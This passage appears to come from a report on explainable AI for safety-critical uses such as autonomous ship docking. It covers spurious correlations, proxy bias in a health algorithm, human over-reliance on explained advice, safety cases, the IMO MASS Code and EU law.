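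Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model after giving more weight to examples that break the unwanted link. A small classifier learns to tell the real pairs of background and bird from pairs in which the bird labels have been shuffled. If $\eta$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the shuffled set, the weight of that example is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Suppose there are 100 photographs of waterbirds, 90 of them on water and 10 on land, and 100 of landbirds with the proportions reversed. Shuffling would give about 50 of each combination. With an ideal classifier, each waterbird on water gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and each waterbird on land gets 50/10, or 5. The two groups then count equally, so the background no longer helps identify the bird. The full method, which also edits some of the images, improved accuracy on the worst-performing group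 by up to 26% over the original model.

Developers can also teach a model the right reasons from the start. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained this way on data with spurious cues performed best on test data without those cues, across three datasets. The docking agent's developers can change the simulated harbour instead, since they have no photographs to reweight. After retraining, they should check the explanations again, because the agent may have learned a different shortcut.

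### Why a low attribution doesn't show fairness

A model can discriminate without using a protected trait, such as race or sex, because other inputs can stand in for it. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 20 points from applicants who live in a certain district. If 90% of one ethnic group and 10% of another live there, the first group loses 18 points on average and the second loses 2. An attribution for ethnic group would be zero, because the model never receives it.

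Adding ethnic group to the inputs wouldn't make the attribution a reliable test. Because ethnic group and district overlap, the trained model might still put nearly all the weight on district. The linear copy of COMPAS erred in the opposite direction, by making race look important.

A protected trait can also be hidden in data that seem unrelated to it. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks could tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, including X-rays from other hospitals. A heat map might highlight part of the chest without showing that the network used it to infer the patient's sex. Finding out whether a model treats groups differently requires comparing its results for those groups.

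### Racial bias found by comparing outcomes

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The program doesn't receive a patient's race. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health and costs. If a score $R$ means the same for both groups, then for any outcome $Y$ it is supposed to predict,

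$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{White}].$$

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same cost of care, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

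The program predicted the cost of care, which its makers had treated as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting it. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

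Attributions would probably not have exposed this bias. They might have shown that past costs and diagnoses raised the score, which is reasonable for a program that predicts costs. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, which the researchers tested by training new models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

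The comparison required information that outsiders seldom get, including the program's scores, the target it was trained on and patients' later health records. It also depended on choosing the right outcome, because an audit of costs alone would have found almost no bias.

### A disagreement alarm for the docking agent

Gjærum and colleagues suggest an alarm for ships based on the gap between the outputs of the docking network and their tree, which was largest when the network failed. They give three possible reasons for a large gap, only the last of which means that the ship is in trouble: the tree may have been trained on too little data from that part of the harbour, the network's behaviour there may be too complicated for the tree, or the network may not have learned a good strategy.

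The example compares two paths from the same starting point, one steered by the network and the other by the tree. On a real ship only the network would be steering, so the alarm would have to compare the two models' commands for the same situation. Small differences in commands can add up to a large difference in the path, so the warning might be much weaker than the example suggests. The tree's commands were also usually least accurate at the start of a docking, far from the harbour, when nothing had gone wrong. An alarm with a single threshold might go off then and stay silent near the quay.

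Before anyone relies on such an alarm, its developers would have to measure how many failures it misses, how often it sounds during successful dockings, and how much warning it gives. Suppose the network fails in 1% of dockings, and the alarm sounds in 90% of the failures and 5% of the successful dockings. In 10,000 dockings, the alarm would catch 90 failures, miss 10 and sound falsely 495 times. Only 15% of the alarms would be correct, and a supervisor might start to ignore them. If the network failed in only 0.1% of dockings, less than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

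Estimating how often the alarm misses failures requires testing it on many failures. If it caught all 30 simulated failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developers should set the threshold on one set of dockings and measure the error rates on another, including dockings with wind and faulty sensors. They should also compare the alarm with a simpler one that sounds when the ship is approaching the quay too fast to stop.

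Some failures would produce no disagreement between the network and the tree. If a sensor reported the wrong distance to the berth, both would receive the same wrong number and might output the same wrong command. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty did not sound for a similar reason.

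## Whether explanations lead people to trust a system correctly

A supervisor who hears an alarm on a docking ship has to decide whether to believe it, and an officer watching the ship has to decide whether to trust the controller's commands. Explanations are supposed to produce appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

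One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for other evidence. The Royal Majesty's officers showed this bias when they kept using their GPS receiver for more than a day after it lost its signal.

### Why more trust is not enough

Suppose an officer gets 100 pieces of advice from a system that is right 75 times. Without explanations, the officer follows 80% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. With explanations, the system seems more competent and the officer follows 96%.

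| Advice | Officer's response | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows (appropriate) | 60 | 72 |
| Right | Overrides (under-reliance) | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong | Follows (over-reliance) | 20 | 24 |
| Wrong | Overrides (appropriate) | 5 | 1 |

The number of appropriate responses rises from 65 to 73, but the officer is no better at telling right advice from wrong and now catches only one of the 25 mistakes. This could still be an improvement if mistakes do little harm. On a ship, a needless override may delay it by a few minutes, while following one wrong command beside the quay may cause a collision.

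*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with much the same pattern. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so someone who always followed its advice would have relied on it appropriately 75% of the time. Participants did so in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of data and an explanation in words. The increase came from following the advice more often, not from recognising mistakes better.

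Counting responses this way also leaves out what people do after they reject advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI's answer is right. The AI is right 10% of the time. When it is wrong, they reject its answer and give their own, which is right 80% of the time for one person and 50% for the other. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but one gets 82% of the answers right and the other 55%.

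Fok and Weld also object that the count judges people with hindsight. They would call reliance appropriate when the system is more likely to be right than the person following it. By that standard, an officer who follows a very reliable system has made a good decision even if the system turns out to be wrong that time. This is a fairer way to judge an officer after an accident, but the count is still useful for testing explanations, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can see whether anyone notices.

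Many studies measure only trust, usually with a questionnaire. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), the average trust score was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. Neither result shows that people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

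### Readable models and unusual flats

Rudin argues for readable models partly because people can see what such models ignore. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary users benefit from this. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its result. The formula used either two inputs or eight, but the researchers chose flats for which both versions nearly always gave the same price, so that only the presentation differed.

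People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The most important test was a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula had the information to see that the price was wrong, but they stayed closer to it than participants with a black box did. A second experiment, with prices at a tenth of the original level, had the same result.

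The other two experiments suggest that the formula made mistakes harder to correct because it took up attention people needed for the flat itself. When participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note to point out unusual flats, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. An officer reading a controller's weights could similarly overlook an unusual boat.

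This is consistent with the finding that readable models help developers. The researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data knew medicine and machine learning, and they had no patient waiting for a decision.

### Explanations and team accuracy

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, which involved identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI alone was 87% accurate and the two together were 75% accurate. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often would have improved their results, even an explanation with no useful content.

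Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with around 100 in each group. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short argument.

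On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, so people and the AI had each corrected some of the other's mistakes. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This pattern did not appear on the book reviews, perhaps because most people found the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

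Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Accuracy didn't change significantly when a person chose the highlights instead of LIME. It also didn't change significantly when the display included an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure, although this did make people less inclined to agree with the AI in those cases.

### Making people think first

People may accept explained advice because they don't examine the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom analyse each recommendation and instead form a general view of the system's competence. The presence of an explanation can then make the system seem more competent, whatever the explanation contains.

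They tested ways to interrupt this habit with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

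| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | With a step that prompts thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The extra step cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people still did much better with no AI on the meals where its advice was wrong. Over all the meals, the extra step made no significant difference. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made over-reliance worse.

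People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A designer who chose the display users rated highest could therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest mistakes. The extra step was most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. Officers on a ship often have no time for this step, because a 30-second delay could use up most of the time they have near the quay.

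### What the combined studies show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score with AI} - \text{average score in the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}},$$

with a small correction for small samples. People with an AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

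Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it. In one set of experiments they cite, an AI that was right 73% of the time raised people's accuracy at identifying birds from 81% to 90%. An equally accurate AI raised people's accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, which is still below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every answer.

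In October 2026, the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draw on 420 papers and again find that people with an AI do better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.35$). This time, people gained more from an AI that gave explanations.

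That is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they improve people's judgement of the advice. The gain is measured against people working alone, so following a strong AI more often would produce it too. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

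*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment with an assistant that answers questions about an AI's advice. Participants who trusted the AI more, or found the explanations more useful, rejected less of its right advice but also accepted more of its wrong advice. As a result, neither trust nor perceived usefulness improved the accuracy of their decisions. Better understanding also partly accounted for the over-reliance, so poor understanding can't be the only cause.

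### When checking is cheaper than solving

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > C,$$

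where $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $L$ is the loss from following wrong advice and $C$ is the effort of checking. If a docking controller fails once in 1,000 dockings, an officer may never have seen it fail and may treat $p$ as zero, however large $L$ is. An explanation can help by reducing $C$.

The researchers tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that named one of four exits from a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. It explained each answer by highlighting its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path. Finding the exit in these mazes took a long time, but following the highlighted path still took little effort. In further experiments, explanations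 reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to read than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Over-reliance also fell when right answers earned more money.

Fok and Weld generalise this into a rule that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They list 29 earlier results. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, teams of people and AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other cases the teams didn't, and in the remaining three they did so both with and without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so the list supports their rule but isn't an independent test of it.

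The same type of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one case but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the highlight confirms the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review. Sources that people can open may also help them check answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

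For a ship, this favours showing the controller's planned track. An officer can compare the track with the radar and the view from the window, and see whether it passes clear of a moored boat. The officer has nothing to check an explanation like "Speed contributed 40 kN" against. But a track doesn't show that the plan is the best one. Fok and Weld expect that people asked which of three exits is nearest would need to see the shortest path to each. Jose and colleagues' display allows a similar comparison for ships by showing the proposed manoeuvre beside an alternative.

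Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because a person who can check the answer doesn't need to know how the system found it. This is reasonable for an officer judging one planned track. But checking that track doesn't help the officer predict what the ship will do at the next berth, which depends on the controller's actual reasons.

### Thirty-four navigators and a collision-avoidance system

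In the most relevant experiment with seafarers, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

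The researchers measured mental workload, the time it took to understand the system's decisions and plans, and situation awareness. Situation awareness is how well a person grasps what is going on. Researchers usually divide it into noticing the relevant facts (level 1), understanding what they mean (level 2) and predicting what will happen next (level 3).

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and plans. At all levels of transparency, complex traffic reduced their awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension. The exception was their understanding of the system's reasoning, which remained good with a more transparent display. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with such displays when time is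 short.

The experiment is part of van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, for which he also observed and interviewed 11 navigators and designed the display with help from five. The thesis includes a systematic review of 17 articles on transparency and human performance. According to Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, the review found that showing an automated system's inner workings improved operators' situation awareness and performance in safety-critical fields without adding to their mental workload. The experiment also found better awareness and no added workload, but comprehension was slower, which a summary of "better performance" can leave out.

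Supervising a ship involves more than interpreting traffic situations. The task could not show whether a navigator would notice a wrong decision after several quiet hours, or take over in time and steer the ship to safety. Nor could it show whether clearly displaying the system's reasoning would make a wrong plan more convincing. The thesis calls transparency an important prerequisite for safe supervision, which fits the results, but transparency alone does not prove that the supervision is safe.

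### Why the navigators' results look better

These results seem more encouraging than those from flats and film reviews, perhaps partly because of who took part. Navigators know what a safe passing distance looks like, so they can use information that would mean nothing to a layperson. The combined studies offer some support for this explanation. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from an AI than others did. Still, expertise doesn't guarantee that people will trust a system correctly, since the Royal Majesty's officers were also professionals.

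The explanations also differed in how easily people could check them. A navigator can check a planned manoeuvre, or a list of the ships that the system classes as a risk, against the traffic. Most of the decision aids gave feature attributions or highlighted words, which describe the model's calculation but don't make its answer easier to check. NTNU's display for seafarers also relies partly on attributions, and its designers have not tested it on users.

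But the largest difference is probably in what the researchers measured. Situation awareness is closer to predicting the model's price for a flat than to noticing that the price is wrong. The experiments with laypeople were also encouraging on prediction, since those who saw a short formula predicted the model's prices better than anyone else. They still failed to correct its worst mistake. The navigators might have done better at correcting mistakes, but a test of their understanding can't show whether they would have.

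Research on self-driving cars has a similar gap. Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, in which the driving experiments had a median of 40 participants. Explanations always significantly improved people's understanding and usually increased their trust, though not always significantly. For autonomous vessels, the researchers found a lack of evidence on how explanations affect trust in practice.

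### Claims about watchkeeping aids

Companies already sell AI systems that help officers keep watch. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (2026) reports that "real-world test data" suggest such aids can reduce the risk of collision, but gives no figures. Its main source, Torsten Pedersen, describes immediate improvements in safety. He took the Orca AI system from small trials to 100 ships at the shipping company Seaspan and now manages ships for CMA CGM. The article's other source is Orca AI's chief executive.

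Both men have a stake in the product's success, and the account doesn't separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes. Pedersen's team also used the system's data to analyse how captains manoeuvred in and out of port and gave them feedback, which could make a fleet safer even if officers ignored every alert. To test the claim, someone would have to compare near misses on ships with and without the aid, over the same period and on similar routes, and record separately how officers responded to right and wrong alerts.

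In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky (2026) worries that officers might learn to recognise the system's conclusions and lose practice in working out how it reached them. He proposes a drill in which the AI assistant gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation. The trainee has to say what the summary claims, what would confirm or contradict it, what is still unknown and when to call the master. The article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of the drill.

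Researchers could turn the drill into the missing experiment. Navigators in a bridge simulator would supervise a series of dockings, a few of them with a planted fault such as a wrong distance to the quay. One group would see only the ship's movements, a second would also see its planned track, and a third would see the feature attributions as well. The researchers would record who took over, how far the ship was from the quay at that point, and how often navigators took over when the controller was docking the ship safely.

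## Using explanations in approval, supervision and accident investigation

Before a cargo ship may dock itself, someone other than its builder must decide that it is safe enough, usually the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) or a classification society acting on that country's behalf. People disagree about whether an approver should ever accept a controller that nobody can explain, and the most developed arguments come from medicine.

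### Explanation or validation

On one view, nobody should approve an opaque system for high-stakes use. Rudin's case for readable models comes close to this. An approver who doesn't know why a system works can't tell whether it will keep working in untested conditions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it can be in medicine, measured accuracy matters more than explaining how a result came about. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. His condition is that regulators should limit a system to the tasks it has been tested for.

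Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map may show which part of a lung a network responded to, but the doctor has to guess what it responded to there and may assume it was what a doctor would look for. They recommend thorough validation, including at other hospitals, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They do think explanations can help developers find faults.

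The comparison with drugs is limited because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a software update can change a ship's controller overnight. The controller may also face situations in a new harbour that no test included.

Glomsrud and colleagues (2019), from the classification society now called DNV, argue in *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels* that the goal is a vessel people have good reason to trust, and that explanations are one means to it. People need different things depending on whether they develop the vessel, assure its safety, use it or meet it at sea. DNV's *Towards trustworthy industrial AI systems* proposes a set of characteristics for trustworthy systems as best practice. DNV sells assurance services for machine learning, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

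An approver can refuse a system that fails in testing without knowing why it failed. The COVID-19 networks' poor results on Spanish X-rays would have ruled them out without any heat map. Heat maps that highlighted the lungs might even have reassured an approver, although heat maps later helped the researchers find the cause of the poor results.

Both testing and explanations can miss faults. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag would have passed validation on its test photographs, but heat maps showed that it relied on the tag. The 31-node Pong tree was readable, but its fault went unnoticed until a program searched for positions from which it could lose.

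An approver therefore shouldn't accept an explanation in place of a test. Explanations are better used to suggest tests that nobody has run and to help decide how far beyond the tested conditions an approval should extend.

### Other evidence, and what explanations add to it

**Scenario testing** puts the ship through many dockings, in simulation and then at full scale. If $n$ independent dockings all succeed, the highest failure rate $p$ still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

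$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 successful dockings, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a ship that docks twice a day would fail about once every 500 days. The calculation also assumes that future dockings resemble the tests, so even a million dockings in still air would not show how well the ship docks in a crosswind.

A readable copy of the controller can show which situations the tests cover poorly. Developers can check which of the docking tree's 312 leaves the test dockings passed through, then start new dockings in the leaves that were missed. They can also test just either side of the tree's thresholds, where the controller's behaviour may change.

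**Formal verification** proves that a statement holds for every situation in a given range. The invented thrust controller, $f = 10 + 10d + 30u + 20du$, orders more reverse thrust the nearer the ship is to the quay ($d$) and the faster it is moving ($u$). Its lowest command for any $d \ge 0.8$ and $u \ge 0.5$ is therefore at the corner of that range:

$$f(0.8,\,0.5) = 10 + 8 + 15 + 8 = 41 \text{ kN}.$$

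For a neural network, a program has to follow the possible ranges of values through every layer. This can take a long time or give limits too wide to be useful. Even a successful proof covers only the command, and whether 41 kN stops the ship depends on its mass, the wind and the thrusters.

Explanations can suggest which statements are worth proving, and a tree that copies a network is easier to verify than the network itself. But a proof about the tree applies to the network only if there is a guaranteed limit on the difference between their outputs. If the tree never outputs less than 41 kN and never differs from the network by more than 5 kN, the network outputs at least 36 kN. An *average* difference of 5 kN doesn't guarantee any minimum, because a single difference could be ten times as large.

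**Runtime limits** restrain the controller while it is working. A separate program could calculate the distance the ship needs to stop,

$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ the deceleration. Suppose the delay is 5 seconds and the ship can slow by 0.02 m/s every second. At 1 m/s it needs 5 + 25 = 30 m, and at half that speed less than 9 m. The program takes over and brakes when the remaining distance falls to this limit, whatever the network is calculating.

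The program can also give a true explanation of its action in one line, such as "Braking: 30 m needed to stop, 30 m left", because this comparison is the whole reason it acted. It needs its own sensor, because if it uses the same faulty distance reading as the network, both will fail together, as the position alarm on the Royal Majesty did with the system it was meant to check. Explaining the commands the network gave just before each intervention could help developers find out why the program keeps having to step in.

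**Logged data** let investigators reconstruct a docking. Recording the docking agent's nine inputs and five commands at each step produces 35,000 numbers over the longest possible attempt of 2,500 steps, or 140 kB at four bytes each. The network takes up less than 700 kB. Both are so small that a company would have no good reason not to keep them, although camera images need far more space.

### From a log to a cause

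Suppose a ship with the invented thrust controller hits the quay, and investigators suspect its distance sensor. They would first run the saved controller on the logged inputs. If it doesn't reproduce the logged commands, the log is faulty or they have the wrong version of the software, and any explanation based on that run would be worthless.

At one moment, the log shows a nearness of 0.5 and a speed of 0.8, for which the controller ordered 47 kN of braking. Harbour cameras show that the nearness was actually 0.9, for which the controller would have ordered 57.4 kN. The sensor error therefore reduced braking by 10.4 kN at that moment.

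This doesn't yet show that the error caused the collision. With correct readings, the controller would have braked harder from early in the approach, and the ship would have been moving more slowly at this point. So the investigators have to replay the whole approach in a simulator with the sensor error removed. If the simulated ship stops in time, and the simulator reproduces the real collision when the error is put back, the error was very probably one of the causes.

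Another possible cause is that the officer had time to take over but trusted a displayed explanation that the ship was braking gently because a large distance remained. The log should therefore include what the officer saw. Investigators can recalculate most explanations later, but without this record they can't tell which one was on the screen.

### Part of a safety case

Developers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. For the docking agent, the main claim might be that it can safely berth one type of cargo ship at three named harbours, in winds of up to 10 m/s, with an officer on the bridge. Several smaller claims would have to support it:

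| Claim | Main evidence | Contribution of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The ship rarely hits the quay in these conditions | Simulated and full-scale dockings | Ideas for harder tests, but no evidence about the failure rate |
| The controller responds to the berth, not to landmarks of the harbour where it trained | Simulated dockings with the landmarks moved | Suspected landmarks, and a further check after retraining |
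| A separate program stops the ship if the controller fails | Tests with planted faults | A true reason for each intervention |
| The officer can take over in time | Simulator trials with planted faults | Whatever improvement the trials measure |

Explanations help most with the claim about landmarks. The developers could generate explanations for 1,000 dockings, including all the failures, and count how often suspected landmarks appear in them. Before moving each landmark in the simulator, they should agree with the approver how large a change in the ship's path would count against the claim.

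The argument has a gap, because the controller might use a landmark that nobody suspected and the explanations didn't reveal. The approver could deal with this by limiting approval to harbours where the ship has docked at full scale. A developer who wanted wider approval would then need to test in more harbours, and more explanations of the old tests wouldn't be enough.

### What the MASS Code requires

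In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code for maritime autonomous surface ships. The text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, so its provisions use the word "should". It covers cargo ships and their remote control centres, but not passenger ferries.

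Under the Code, software should be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", including all its decision-making. The Code doesn't define "explainable", but its stated aim is for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with auditable data sources and design documents. A developer could take this to mean keeping good records, while an approver might expect a reason for every turn the ship makes. The chapter doesn't specify how accurate an explanation must be, so each flag state will have to decide.

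The provisions on alerts are more specific. IMO wants one alert per situation where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. The station that handles the alert should also show its cause on request. A critical system should raise an alert when it leaves, or is about to leave, the conditions it was designed for, which is the kind of alert the Royal Majesty's officers needed.

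Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions as appropriate, and override it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, and whoever takes control should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so.

That could be hard to achieve near a quay. If a ship is 40 m from the quay, moving at 1 m/s, and needs 30 m to stop, its officer has 10 seconds to decide. A better design would have the ship stop and hold its position before handing over control. The Code allows for this with "fallback states", which are predefined safe conditions that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits.

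NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which discusses a draft of the Code, points to a tension between its definition of an autonomous function as one that acts without human intervention and its requirement for human oversight. The two are compatible if a person can intervene but usually doesn't need to. Under the adopted text, however, operators are also expected to be "always" able and prepared to take over without risk to the task, which is demanding given the research on how poorly people monitor reliable systems.

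For accident investigation, ships should keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct a complete record of operations, including any automated decisions. Investigators can request the data, which would help them replay the collision with the quay, provided the record identifies the exact version of the network.

The approval process has five steps, from preliminary design to operation, and holds an autonomous ship to the level of safety expected of a conventional one. The test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs. Simulation may supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them, so the NTNU agent, which has docked only in a simulator, would not qualify. Software updates can also lead to a new survey. Retraining changes nearly every weight in a network, so a developer who retrains a controller should expect to repeat the explanations as well as the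 tests.

### The way to a mandatory code

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept the earlier date but accepted that it might have to revisit the target for adoption.

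Until then, governments and companies are supposed to report on their use of the voluntary Code in an "experience-building phase", but the working group ran out of time to design this phase. The committee also postponed a Saudi Arabian proposal to add provisions on how people and automation interact, and wants to consider it during the same phase. Work on drafting the binding rules is due in 2028, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026).

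The committee is next scheduled to meet in December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). A working group is expected to draw up the framework and a reporting form at that session. The form could start to fill the gap in evidence about explanations at sea if it recorded what operators saw before they took over, how long they had and whether they were right to intervene. It would miss most of this information if it covered only accidents.

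### EU law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and supply instructions that describe their accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias and stop the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

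These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems. An amending law has since postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 applies only to listed uses, so in practice it probably won't take effect until December 2027.

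Very little of this applies directly to a docking cargo ship. A separate EU directive covers marine equipment, and the Act only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical standards under that directive. Articles 13 and 14 may apply directly to some leisure boats, which come under a different directive. Steering a ship isn't among the high-risk uses the Act lists, so the owner of a damaged boat can't rely on Article 86.

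The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this right means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

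The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the assessment had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. The explanation also has to describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so a plausible but unfaithful account would not meet the requirement. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

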